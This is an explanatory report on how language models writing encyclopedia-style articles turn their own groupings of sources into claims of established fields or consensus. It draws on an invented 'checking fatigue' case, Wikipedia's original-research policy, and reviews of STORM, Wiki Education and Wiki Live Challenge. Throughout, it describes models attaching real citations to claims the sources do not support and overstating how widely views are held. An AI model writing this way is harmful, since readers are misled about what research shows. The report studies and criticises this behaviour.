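# Do language models present new groupings as settled fields or consensus when they write reference articles?

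## What is the difference between grouping works together and reporting that a field exists?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, using patterns learned from its training text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. Many of these products can also fetch web pages or papers that match a question, a step called retrieval, and the model then uses them to write its answer. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, notes that retrieval can improve accuracy but does not eliminate errors, because the model still writes its answer by prediction.

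Language models can be used for reference synthesis, which means gathering many sources into one overview, as an encyclopedia article or a literature survey does. Some projects have tried this on the scale of a whole encyclopedia. The AI company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025, and it soon held almost 900,000 English-language pages, according to Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models generate roughly 1.3 million articles from memory, without retrieval.

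Someone writing an overview has to put the sources under headings, and placing five papers under "Checking fatigue" is a decision about layout. If the writer also says that checking fatigue is an established field, that is a claim about what researchers do. It can be false even if all five papers exist and the writer has summarised each of them correctly.

### Four claims of rising strength

A sentence about a group of works can commit its writer to any of these:

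1. The grouping claim: this overview puts these works together.
2. The name claim: some authors already use this name for them.
3. The field claim: these works form a recognised field, or their authors form a recognised school.
4. The consensus claim: most researchers in the field agree on a certain view.

The claim that an overview groups certain works together becomes true when the writer groups them. The grouping may be unhelpful, and a heading may misdescribe the works under it, but the claim doesn't require anyone else to have treated them as a group.

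The claim that these works share an established name needs support from a published text, by someone other than the overview's writer, that uses the name for them. A single quotation can be enough, but it must use the name for the works themselves. Researchers often coin a name for an effect they have found, which doesn't make it a name for everyone else's work on the subject.

Whether a field exists depends on whether the people working in it treat their work as one subject. The signs of this are shared names, mutual citation, reviews, meetings or journals. Sociologists have studied the smaller units of science, which they call specialties, since the 1960s. Morris and van der Veer Martens, quoted in *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2019), define a specialty as a network of researchers who tend to study the same topics,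 go to the same conferences, read and cite each other's papers and publish in the same journals. *Bibliometric Approximation of a Scientific Specialty* (2017) adds the test of whether the people who produce the work can mostly regard each other as peers and potential reviewers.

It can be hard to establish whether a field exists. "iMetrics" is an umbrella name for the quantitative study of information and of science itself. Wouters and Leydesdorff had concluded that it seemed to have formed a stable field. Van den Besselaar disagreed after studying how the relevant journals cited one another, because the cluster around the journal *Scientometrics* was very mixed and changed from year to year. *Information Metrics (iMetrics)* (2012) returned to the question using documents from the three journals that publish most of this research. It measured how similar the three sets were, to learn how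 much variety is normal within the specialty, and then compared each set with documents from outside it. Even specialists in measuring fields disagreed about whether their own work formed one, and they needed measurements to address the question. Someone who has read only five abstracts can't report that a field exists without similar evidence.

A school is narrower than a field. It is a set of authors who share a position and are recognised, by themselves or others, as sharing it. One field may contain several schools that reject each other's views.

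A claim of consensus needs evidence of opinion, such as a survey of researchers, a statement by a body that represents them, or a review that tallies their stated positions. It also needs a field or some other definite group of experts, because "most researchers" has to mean most of some group. A field can exist without consensus, since plenty of fields consist largely of argument. If three experiments get the same result, that is a reason to believe the result, but it is poor evidence of what the profession thinks.

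### An invented example: "checking fatigue"

The following case is fictional. Three research groups have published five papers on whether people check the answers that chatbots give them.

| Paper | Group | Uses the name "checking fatigue" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | People check less over time |
| B | 1 | Yes | People check less over time |
| C | 2 | No | People check less over time |
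| D | 2 | No | No change over time |
| E | 3 | No | Did not measure change over time |

Suppose five papers come from research groups that do not cite one another, and no review, conference or journal connects their work. A user gives the papers to a language model and asks for an encyclopedia-style overview. The model writes that checking fatigue is an established field whose scholars agree that people check chatbot answers less over time, and it cites all five papers.

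The grouping claim is true because the papers share a topic, and a reader interested in that topic would be glad to find them in one place.

The claim about the name holds for two of the five papers. Group 1 uses "checking fatigue" for its own result, and even there the term names an effect rather than a body of research. Nobody has applied the name to the other two groups' work, and it would fit some of that work badly because paper D found no such fatigue and paper E did not look for it.

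The claim that a field exists is false, because the three groups share no name or venue and, judging by their reference lists, may not know of one another.

The claim of consensus fails because there is no field whose scholars could agree, nobody has asked these researchers what they think, and their results differ. Three of the four papers that measured change over time found a decline, but two of those three came from the same group. Counted by group, one found a decline both times, one got a mixed result, and one did not measure change.

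All five citations nonetheless lead to real papers about people checking chatbot answers, and three of the papers report that people check less over time. None of the five supports the words "established field", because none is about whether such a field exists.

### The School of Names

The same confusion occurs in the history of Chinese philosophy. In the 2nd century BCE, Han dynasty archivists sorted earlier thinkers into six schools. They put several men known for paradoxes and arguments about language under the label "School of Names", including Gongsun Long, who is known for the thesis that a white horse is not a horse. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *School of Names* entry, Chris Fraser calls the school "a taxonomical fiction". The men never formed a distinct circle or movement around any doctrine, and their interests overlapped heavily with those of thinkers the archivists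 placed in other schools. Fraser finds it unclear why Yin Wen is one of the seven men on the Han list, since neither of the two main sources on him credits him with any views on language.

The grouping claim and the name claim are both true here, and the name is very old. The claim that these men were a school is false, because they had no common position, even though others recognised them as one. Human scholars made this mistake long before language models existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy in Han Dynasty China*, the better-known categories "Confucianism", "Daoism" and "Legalism", as applied to earlier thinkers, were also created in the Han period.

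LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that Saeed and Razniewski generated, has an article on the same subject, which GPT-5-mini wrote without retrieval. *School of Names* begins, "The School of Names was an intellectual movement in Warring States China". Later sections give the movement practitioners, doctrines, a decline and a legacy. The article doesn't mention that archivists made the grouping afterwards. One article can't show how often models do this, and the model inherited the label rather than coining it. But in this case it turned a claim about a name into a claim about a movement, with no sign of doubt.

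The article also makes a more familiar kind of mistake by listing Yang Xiong among the movement's notable figures. He is not one of the seven men on the Han list, and he lived about two centuries after the Qin dynasty ended the tradition of court disputation. Anyone can correct this error by checking the list and a few dates. The word "movement" is harder to correct because the objection to it concerns the relationships among all the men on the list.

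### How the fault differs from ordinary hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for the false or made-up material language models produce. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe it as "plausible yet incorrect statements". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with knowledge about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with material the user supplied. Invented references are a well-known case of hallucination, but they are a separate problem from the one this report covers.

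Every statement about an individual paper in the checking-fatigue overview could be correct. The error is in a sentence about the papers as a set. A fact-checker will find no source that contradicts that sentence, because researchers do not normally write that they are not a field.

The overview's false claim that a field exists could still be called a hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses a definition broad enough to include text "unsupported by external evidence", which covers the overview's sentence. The case for treating this fault separately is mostly practical, since the usual tests for hallucination are poorly suited to finding it.

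Saeed and Razniewski tested their articles in the standard way. They broke each sampled article into atomic claims (single short statements) and had a model check each one against Wikipedia or selected websites and label it supported, refuted or insufficient. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were insufficient. A sentence such as "checking fatigue is an established field" would probably be labelled insufficient, along with many obscure statements that may well be true. The researchers acknowledge that an article that scores well can still be "misleadingly organized".

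Another of their experiments suggests that presentation can change substantially with little change in factual precision. Models wrote about the same subjects under three editorial personas: left-leaning, neutral and conservative. In GPT-5-mini's article on the Malay people, the left-leaning version had 13 words from a list typical of that outlook, against 2 in the neutral version, while the basic facts stayed the same. Across the experiment, changing the persona shifted factual precision by no more than 3.6 percentage points for a given model and topic. The parallel is loose because the word lists measure vocabulary and are weak evidence about headings.

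Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, come closer. They showed that models can combine individually verifiable facts into a false paragraph by mixing up different people or things that share a name. Scoring methods that check facts one at a time rated such paragraphs too highly. When Chiang and Lee corrected for the mix-ups, the scores of four widely used open models fell by more than 10%. The cause is different in the checking-fatigue case, where nobody has confused one paper with another. In both cases, though, checking each fact separately does not establish that the paragraph as a whole is true.

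### Why grouping is not itself the fault

Models, like anyone else, should still sort works under headings, because five summaries in random order are not an overview. In the *Discours préliminaire à l'Encyclopédie*, his 1751 introduction to the French encyclopedia, Jean le Rond d'Alembert compared a system of knowledge to a map of the world. He held that there could be as many systems as there are map projections, each perhaps with some advantage of its own. Something placed in one class because of one property often belongs equally well in another because of a different property, so any general division has to be partly arbitrary. He chose a division anyway, and told his readers that he did not believe it was the only one or the best.

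Medical reviewers have turned much the same attitude into a rule. Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, wrote a checklist for reviews that cannot pool their results into one statistical estimate, which they put at about 32% of systematic reviews of health interventions. Under the first item, reviewers describe the groups they sorted the studies into, justify them, and explain any changes made after the original plan. Under the last item, they report the limitations of those groupings. Both items presuppose that the groups are the reviewers' own work.

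Different models also group the same material differently. When Saeed and Razniewski compared three models' articles on the Association for Computational Linguistics, a learned society, each had its own section structure. This is fine if readers know that the structure is one option among several, but a generated encyclopedia makes that hard to see. Hadad and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's readers can follow disputes through citations and edit histories, while Grokipedia gives them a single finished text, with the model choosing sources and resolving any disagreements between them as it writes. A reader who sees the heading "Checking fatigue" there cannot tell whether researchers use the term or the model made it up. The checking-fatigue sentence would also break Wikipedia's rule against combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states.

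## What does Wikipedia's ban on original research allow and forbid?

Wikipedia's volunteer editors write its rules, including three core content policies. The neutral point of view policy requires articles to describe competing views without taking sides. The verifiability policy requires material that readers can trace to a reliable published source. The third policy, the ban on original research, bears most directly on invented fields because it covers a writer's own conclusions from real sources as well as claims with no source.

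### What counts as original research

As of April 2024, Wikipedia's no original research policy defined original research as material, such as facts, allegations and ideas, "for which no reliable, published source exists". The definition also covered any analysis or synthesis of published work that reached or implied a conclusion the sources did not state. Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which describes restrictions that editors adopted in 2026, repeats this definition almost word for word.

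A source has to exist for every claim, but the article doesn't always have to cite it. An editor can write that Paris is the capital of France without a footnote, because nobody is likely to object and everyone knows that sources exist. Quotations need a citation, and so does anything that other editors have challenged or are likely to challenge. The source can be in any language and needn't be online. Adding footnotes doesn't guarantee that a sentence complies with the policy.

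A source must also support the material directly, which means it contains the information explicitly. None of the five checking-fatigue papers directly supports the words "established field".

Wikipedia's ban on original research applies even to correct claims. Suppose an editor has read everything on how people check chatbot answers and correctly judges that a new field is forming. The editor still can't say so on Wikipedia until a reliable source has published that judgement. A claim that breaks the policy may therefore be true, but readers have no published source to check it against.

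### Primary, secondary and tertiary sources

The policy sorts sources by their distance from what they describe. A primary source is close to an event and is often written by someone who took part. A scientific paper that reports its author's own experiment is a primary source for the result. A secondary source is at least one step removed from the event and analyses or interprets primary material, as a review article does with the research papers in a field. Tertiary sources, such as encyclopedias and many introductory textbooks, summarise primary and secondary sources. Wikipedia classes itself as a tertiary source.

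Under the policy, editors may use a primary source for plain descriptions that any educated person could check against the source without specialist knowledge. To interpret a primary source, they need a secondary source that makes the same interpretation. They also may not base a whole article on primary sources.

All five checking-fatigue papers are primary sources for their own results. An editor could cite paper D for the statement that its researchers found no change over time. Saying that papers A to D belong to one body of research is an interpretation, so an editor would need a review or similar source to support it. An article based only on these five papers would conflict with the ban even if it didn't use the words "established field".

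The same document can be a primary source for one statement and a secondary source for another. The policy's example is a military historian's book on the Second World War, which is secondary on the war and primary where the author recalls serving in it. Many research papers are also both, because they open with a survey of earlier work. If the introduction to paper E described research on checking fatigue as a field, an editor could cite that published statement, but it would be weak support because the policy warns against relying on passing comments.

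### Joining source A to source B

If A appears in one reliable source and B in another, an editor may report both, but combining them to imply a conclusion, C, that appears in neither is improper synthesis and is not allowed. An editor may write "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has already published that argument about the article's topic. The same rule applies to statements from different parts of a single source.

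The policy illustrates this with two sentences about the United Nations. Both begin with the organisation's stated objective of maintaining international peace and security. One continues, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars throughout the world", which implies that the UN has failed. The other continues, "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars throughout the world", which implies that it has done rather well. Both sentences give the same facts, but the second replaces "but" with "and" and adds "only".

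Neither fact shows how well the UN has done, because that depends on how many wars there would have been without it. A historian could use evidence to argue that it has done well or badly, and an editor could then report that argument. Someone who checked only the objective and the number of wars would approve both sentences, although they imply opposite conclusions. Fact-checking one claim at a time misses invented fields for much the same reason.

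Overviews of research rely heavily on connecting words. If a model writes that group 2 "extended" group 1's finding on checking fatigue, the verb implies that group 2 knew of the finding and set out to develop it, but the groups in the example do not cite each other. "Building on this work" and "a second strand of the literature" can have the same effect, and a writer may add such phrases only to make the paragraph flow.

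Another example comes from a Wikipedia article about two authors, whom the policy calls Smith and Jones. Smith accused Jones of plagiarism for copying references from another author's book, and Jones replied that scholars may use other people's books to find references. Editors could report this exchange because their sources discussed the dispute. The policy contrasts it with a paragraph that used a Harvard writing manual to imply that Jones was innocent. The manual requires writers to cite the source they consulted, but it does not call a breach of that rule plagiarism.

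The manual is a real source, and the paragraph may have described it accurately, but the manual contains nothing about Smith and Jones. An editor applied its general definition to a particular case. To keep the paragraph, editors would need a reliable source that makes the same point about the same dispute.

This rules out an otherwise good way to defend a claim that a field exists. An editor could cite Morris and van der Veer Martens's definition of a specialty, cite evidence that certain researchers attend the same conferences and publish in the same journals, and conclude that these researchers form a specialty. Even if every step were sound, this would be improper synthesis on Wikipedia until someone had published the conclusion. An encyclopedia can cite research that measures whether a specialty exists, such as the iMetrics study, but an editor who does the same work is supposed to publish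 it elsewhere.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, has said that some people understand why editors shouldn't combine experimental results into a new theory of physics but don't see that the same applies to history. A claim that a field exists is also a claim about recent history, namely who worked with whom and what they thought they were doing.

### Claims about consensus and minority views

Wikipedia has a stricter sourcing rule for claims of academic consensus. To write that all or most scholars hold a view, an editor needs a reliable source that directly states this. Without one, the editor should attribute each opinion to the particular people who hold it. Editors' own assessment of the literature doesn't count, so a Wikipedia article should never be the first publication to declare a consensus.

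Twenty papers with the same result would not meet this rule, while a single good review stating that most researchers accept the result could.

A failed Wikipedia proposal on citing consensus would have taken a looser approach. Editors would have surveyed a subject extensively themselves and, if the survey proved controversial, discussed it until they agreed. They would then have cited the most reliable tertiary sources, preferably three or four. A language model that reads forty abstracts and writes "researchers agree" does roughly what the proposal described, except that nobody has discussed the survey and the reader can't see it.

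Editors can't simply avoid the subject of who believes what. The no original research policy requires them to indicate how prevalent a view is when they include it, and whether a majority or a minority holds it. It quotes three tests from Wales:

- If a majority holds the view, it should be easy to support it with commonly accepted reference texts.
- If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent adherents.
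- If an extremely small minority holds it, it does not belong in Wikipedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in some ancillary article.

Wikipedia would probably exclude the idea of checking fatigue under the last test, because no reference text covers it and the only people known to hold it are the members of group 1.

Wales's test for significant minorities is the easiest to pass by mistake, because a model can attach names to almost any position, and a list of people whose papers fit a heading looks just like a list of people who hold a view. Chris Fraser's objection to the School of Names applies here too, since the Han archivists could name seven members who shared no doctrine. To use the test properly, an editor has to find a source for each adherent in which that person states the view or someone else reports that they hold it.

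### Summaries, calculations and headings

The policy allows editors to put a source into their own words as long as they keep its substance, and recommends this as the best way to write an article. They may also translate sources faithfully, transcribe recordings, and describe what a chart or map plainly shows. They may do routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out a person's age, if editors agree that the result is correct and reflects the sources fairly. They should not compare statistics from sources that used different methods.

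Applied to sentences about the checking-fatigue papers, the rules would probably work out like this:

| Sentence | Permissible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paper D found no change over time. | Yes | It plainly describes a primary source. |
| Group 1 calls the decline "checking fatigue". | Yes | Group 1's papers contain the name. |
| Three of the four papers that measured change found a decline. | Doubtful | The count is simple, but the papers may have measured checking differently. |
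| Group 2 extended group 1's work. | No | No source reports the connection. |
| Checking fatigue is an established field. | No | No source states this. |
| Most researchers accept that people check less over time. | No | No source reports what most researchers think. |

The count of papers is also doubtful because readers may take "three of the four" as a verdict on the question.

New names need sources too. If an overview's writer coins a term, an editor can't present it as the name of anything, because no published source contains it. If researchers coined the term, an article may report that they use it. But the policy rules out articles on topics for which editors can find no reliable independent sources, and group 1's two papers are not independent sources on group 1's own term. "Checking fatigue" could therefore appear in a sentence about group 1, but it could not yet be the title of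 an article.

Headings are harder to judge because editors have to choose them and the policy has no separate rule for them. It holds image captions to the same standard as the body of an article, and it forbids editors to use their own images to introduce unpublished ideas. It would be odd to treat headings more leniently than captions. On that reading, an editor could use the heading "Studies of how people check chatbot answers" because it only describes what follows, but would need a source for "The checking-fatigue school" because it presents the authors as a school.

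Human editors run into this problem with events as well as papers. In *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 48*, an archive of disputes raised by editors, one editor asked whether the article "2019–2021 Persian Gulf crisis" should exist. Almost all the incidents in it already had their own articles. The editor complained that the article combined them into one big crisis "that doesn't seem to exist in reliable sources".

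The article had begun as part of a longer one on relations between Iran and the United States, and editors had split it off because of its size. One editor objected that this decision about length had produced a page whose title asserted that there had been a crisis. Another editor could have answered the objection by finding good sources that used the term for the whole period, but not by checking the individual incidents.

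The order in which an editor presents sources can also imply a conclusion. If an editor describes five papers by date, readers may infer that each one improved on the last, and a negative result placed at the end may look like a refutation. Since any order implies something, the strictest reading of the ban on implied conclusions would make articles impossible to write. Editors have to judge how strong the implication is, and they use the noticeboard when they disagree.

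### The rules on model-written text

These policies already applied to text from language models, but a volunteer may need hours to check an article that a person generated in a minute. In August 2025 English Wikipedia adopted a speedy-deletion rule, G15, for pages that a model generated and no human reviewed. Administrators can delete such pages without the usual week-long discussion.

G15, the speedy deletion rule, depends on obvious signs. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", citations to papers that do not exist, and citations to irrelevant sources, such as beetle research in a computer science article. The checking-fatigue overview would not qualify for deletion under G15, since its citations are real and on topic. The information page on large language models describes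 G15's criteria as "fairly technical" and notes that they seldom apply.

A Wikipedia guideline from 24 November 2025 told editors not to use language models to generate new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors saw the guideline as a placeholder.

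A fuller version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models followed on 20 March 2026. It prohibits editors from using models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. The vote was 40 to 2, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, and Adair reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion. German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February, with support from almost two-thirds of participants, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

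Opinion among editors had changed quickly. They and the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, had resisted blanket rules because Wikipedia already used some automation and AI tools might help editors later. An earlier attempt to expand the November guideline had failed. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March version, told 404 Media that reports about model-written text had since multiplied and that editors "were being overwhelmed". Lebleu also worried about AI agents, which can edit all day and night. Early in March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Some editors wanted to go further, and David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the new rule wasn't strict enough.

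The only reason the guideline gives for banning model-written text is that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". It doesn't list those policies. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the trade publication *Search Engine Journal* singled out verifiability and the ban on original research.

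Wikipedia's information page on large language models has a fuller explanation, part of which closely matches the checking-fatigue case. It says that models sometimes draw conclusions that seem familiar but appear in no single reliable source. The page treats this as equivalent in practice to original research, "or worse, outright fabrication". It supports this with an account of how models work and one worked example about an invented animal species. It does not count how often models present their own groupings as fields, so it is better evidence of Wikipedia editors' concerns than of how common the fault is.

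The ban on model-written text also shifts the burden of proof. Under the original-research policy alone, an editor who doubted the checking-fatigue overview would have to explain which sentence went beyond its sources, which takes some knowledge of the subject. Now an editor who is reasonably certain that a model wrote the text can remove it without identifying a fault, and anyone who wants it back has to show that it complies. This helps when a fault is hard to see in individual sentences, but editors will also remove some sound text, including overviews whose groupings a published review would support.

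All of this depends on knowing where the text came from, and according to the information page, editors very often can't be certain. Under the guideline, they shouldn't impose sanctions based on writing style alone, because some people write like models. Alex Lum, an Australian administrator on the site, told Information Age that many volunteers treat em dashes as a clear sign of AI writing, although Wikipedia's own style uses them. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia has also shown a warning to users who paste text containing metadata from major chatbots, but this doesn't catch text without that metadata.

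The March guideline at first let editors use models to suggest "refinements" to their own writing, but within a week the wording had narrowed to "basic copyedits", as Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) shows. According to the information page, these are corrections to spelling, punctuation and simple formatting, and small stylistic repairs such as splitting an overlong sentence. A human has to review every change, because a model can change a passage's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it. For example, a model asked to tighten "two papers by one group found" might produce "research has found", which makes a much larger claim.

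Editors may also use models to translate articles from other language editions. They can keep a raw translation in a draft or in their own user space while they work on it, but they have to tag it immediately as needing review by someone skilled in both languages. Even a perfect translation would carry over any unsupported grouping in the original, so the translator also has to check the article's claims against its sources.

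Wikipedia's ban on generated text does not cover indirect help. An editor may ask a model to criticise an article, suggest ideas for a new one or propose an outline. According to the information page, editors should treat the answers as unreliable, get to know the sources on the subject, and judge each suggestion for neutrality and verifiability. An editor could still take the heading "Checking fatigue" from a model's outline, write every sentence beneath it by hand and cite each one correctly. The article would comply with that ban but would break the original-research policy if the heading presented the model's grouping as a field.

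## What have reviewers found in encyclopedia articles written by models?

Wikipedia's editors banned model-written text based on their own experience with it. Since 2024, several groups of reviewers have examined such text more systematically. Most checked individual sentences against sources, which can't directly reveal an invented field. But some also recorded places where a model had connected unrelated sources. That error is closely related to inventing a field, because in both cases the article contains a claim about a relationship that is not found in any source.

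### How STORM writes an article

Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, described STORM, a system from Stanford University that researches and writes a Wikipedia-style article when a user gives it only a title. It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that far stronger ones have since replaced, so its scores are now history. Its method is still relevant because later systems, including LLMpedia, also settle the headings before they write the text. STORM works in four stages:

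1. The model lists related subjects, and the program fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. From these the model makes up several perspectives on the subject. For the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics, one might be that of an event planner, who would want to know about transport and budgets.
2. The model simulates an interview from each perspective. It plays both a Wikipedia writer who asks questions and an expert who answers them from web searches, for up to five rounds. A filter that follows Wikipedia's guidelines removes untrustworthy sources.
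3. The model drafts an outline from the title alone, relying on what it learned in training. It then revises the outline in the light of the interviews.
4. For each section, the program selects the collected sources that are closest in meaning to the section's headings. The model writes the section from them and adds citations. Finally it removes repetition and writes an introduction.

An invented grouping could enter an article during the last two stages. The model drafts the headings from memory, and the headings then determine which sources it receives while writing. Suppose the outline for an article on chatbots contained the heading "Checking fatigue". The program would search for similar text and probably return papers C and D, which never use the name, along with A and B. The model would then cite all four under a name that only one group uses. The model might drop the heading because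 of the interviews, but no stage checks whether anyone else uses the name. Shao and colleagues note that section titles don't require citations.

The STORM researchers scored the outlines by comparing their headings with those in the human-written Wikipedia article on the same subject. One measure was a soft form of recall, which gives partial credit for headings with similar meanings. The score is the size of the overlap between the two sets of headings divided by the size of the human set. GPT-4 scored 87.66% from the title alone and 92.73% with the full STORM method, so the headings it produced from memory were already close to those human editors had chosen. But this measure only shows whether an outline covers the human headings. An outline that matched all of them and added "The checking-fatigue school" would score almost the same.

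### What ten Wikipedia editors found in STORM's articles

Ten Wikipedia editors, each with at least 500 edits and more than a year's experience, then reviewed the finished articles. The researchers picked 20 subjects at random and generated two articles on each, one with STORM and one with a simpler system that also searched the web and followed an outline. Two editors judged each pair, and they preferred STORM's article in 26 of the 40 comparisons. On a seven-point scale, they rated its organisation at 4.00 on average, against 3.25 for the simpler system. The two systems scored about the same on verifiability (3.80 and 3.85), which the researchers defined by Wikipedia's standard of "verifiable with no original research".

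STORM's more thorough research therefore brought no gain on the one measure that covers original research. Shao and colleagues examined the 14 comparisons that STORM lost, setting aside three in which the editor's preference contradicted the editor's own ratings. In more than half of the other 11, the editor gave STORM the lower score for verifiability. This was typically because STORM's article made an unverifiable connection between two pieces of retrieved information, or between a piece of information and the subject.

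STORM collected about 100 sources per article. More sources usually improve an article, but they also give the writer more chances to connect unrelated things. A hundred sources can form 4,950 pairs, compared with 780 for forty sources.

In their written comments, the editors complained 11 times about the model joining unrelated material, second only to the 12 complaints about emotional or biased wording. One editor objected to a long digression about the band KISS in an article on an Australian football final. Another wrote of the article on Typhoon Hinnamnor that "links to climate change shouldn't be made unless explicitly connected by the source", which nearly restates Wikipedia's rule against improper synthesis. Five comments concerned the organisation of sections, but the examples the researchers printed are about too many headings.

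A separate check used a small model, Mistral 7B-Instruct, to test citations, and it classified 84.83% of the sentences in STORM's articles as supported by the cited passages. One of the researchers then read all the sentences marked unsupported in ten articles. Some were acceptable or had no citation. The most common real error was an improper link between different pieces of information. Others included inaccurate paraphrase and irrelevant sources.

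In one such case, STORM wrote that religion had always been the paramount aspect of Hawaiian life in Lahaina, a town on Maui. The cited source discusses religion in Hawaiian life but doesn't mention Lahaina. The model applied a general statement to a particular case, like the Wikipedia editor who used a Harvard writing manual to settle a plagiarism dispute. Calling five papers a field instead generalizes from particular cases, but it also requires an inference that isn't in the sources.

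This evidence is suggestive but has several weaknesses. The editors agreed only loosely about verifiability, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.388 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They didn't rate the human-written articles on the same scale, so nobody knows how many bad connections they would have found there. The articles they commented on were mostly about places, storms, films and sporting events, which give a model little occasion to declare a school of thought.

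### Have later reviews found the same problem?

Wiki Education trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them university students. Its January 2026 post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, describes a review of new articles from its own programmes. Staff ran 3,078 articles written since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects model-written text, and it flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking those articles by hand.

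Reviewers expected to find many fabricated citations, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification because they contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources that didn't include the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

Wiki Education's figure isn't comparable with STORM's 85%, although it sounds far worse. It is a share of articles, which people of varying skill wrote with ordinary chatbots, and staff checked the sources themselves. STORM's figure is a share of sentences, which a purpose-built system wrote and a small model judged. Wiki Education also doesn't sort the failures by cause. Some sentences may have combined two sources improperly, while others may have been true but cited to the wrong source, or invented.

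Wiki Education's mid-year update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), still calls verifiability the central concern. It reports that chatbots frequently attach claims to sources that don't contain them. The share of student work that Pangram flagged had fallen to just above 10%, but staff attribute the drop to their own training and warnings, so it isn't evidence that the models had improved.

Wiki Education also surveyed students in seven classes about how they used AI tools. None reported using a model to draft text, but they found models very helpful for spotting gaps in articles, including missing sections, and for suggesting categories. The way a model divides up a subject can therefore reach Wikipedia even when people write every sentence themselves.

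In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test similar to the STORM study. They tested eleven deep research agents, which are models that search the web in many steps and write a cited report. In December 2025, the agents wrote articles on the subjects of 100 recent Wikipedia "Good Articles", which have passed a formal review by editors. A judging model then compared each generated article with the human one on 39 criteria taken from Wikipedia's guidelines.

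The best agent, Google's Gemini-3-pro Deep Research, won 58% of these comparisons. An open-source system running on GPT-5 won 54%. The judge was also a Google model, which may have helped Google's agent, but its judgements matched those of human annotators in about 84% of a sample of 390. So by the end of 2025, the best agents' articles were roughly as well written as reviewed Wikipedia articles.

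They did less well on citations. Sources supported 67.6% of the GPT-5 system's cited statements, the highest share of any system, and contradicted only about 3%. In most of the remaining cases the cited page presumably didn't contain the information, but the checking program couldn't read some pages behind paywalls, so Wang and colleagues treat the measure as supplementary. Still, Wiki Education's staff describe the same pattern, in which the cited sources are real but don't contain the information.

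One of the 39 criteria directly concerns claims of consensus. It penalises unsupported attributions and lists suspect phrases such as "many scholars state", "research has shown" and "is widely regarded as". Wang and colleagues report combined scores for three broad groups of criteria, but no separate score for this one. They also had no specific test for original research, which the Good Article rules explicitly forbid. For that part of the rules, they checked how many of Wikipedia's facts an article covers and whether its citations support its statements.

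The checking-fatigue overview could do well on a test like this, despite the words "established field". *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a systematic review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, describes a similar but broader gap between how researchers define the automation of Wikipedia for their experiments and how editors seem to see it.

None of these later reviews repeats the STORM editors' count of bad connections, so it isn't clear whether that error has become rarer. The best evidence that it persists comes from examples editors have collected.

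### What do Wikipedia's editors see in practice?

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia editors who look for undisclosed model-written text, keeps a field guide called *Signs of AI writing*, with examples from articles and drafts. The guide is advice rather than policy, and its editors warn that people write in these ways too, since models learned from human writing. Several of the signs are claims about what a group of people think or do that the sources don't support.

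The first is exaggerating how many sources hold an opinion. According to the guide, chatbots often present the view of one or two sources as widely held, or refer to several "reviewers" or "scholars" while citing only one person. An article on the singer María Zardoya stated that "several publications" had described her work as bridging worlds through music, but cited two. Exaggerating the number of scholars who hold a view in the same way creates a false impression of consensus.

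A harder case is an article on the Kwararafa confederacy, a historical power in what is now Nigeria. It stated that "modern researchers treat Kwararafa as a fluid political and cultural formation". The guide lists this sentence under vague attribution. It could well be true, and a good review article might say the same thing. But readers can't tell which researchers it refers to, or whether the model found the agreement stated in a source or inferred it from a few sources.

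Another sign comes from articles whose titles are descriptions. Wikipedia has many lists that exist only because an editor found them useful, and a model asked to introduce one may define it as though it existed outside Wikipedia. One introduction began by calling the "List of songs about Mexico" a "curated compilation of musical works", though only the people writing the page had curated it. This is the plainest form of presenting a grouping as a real entity, and the word "list" makes it easy to notice, whereas under the title "Mexico song tradition" the same sentence would have looked like a fact about music.

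The guide also includes an example from a draft article on "AI Visibility Optimization", which the draft said consists of three key layers, each a marketing practice with its own name and abbreviation. Editors included the example because of its formatting, and marketers may already have been using the umbrella term. But the sentence has the same form as an invented grouping, because it puts practices that already have names under another name and describes them as parts of one structure.

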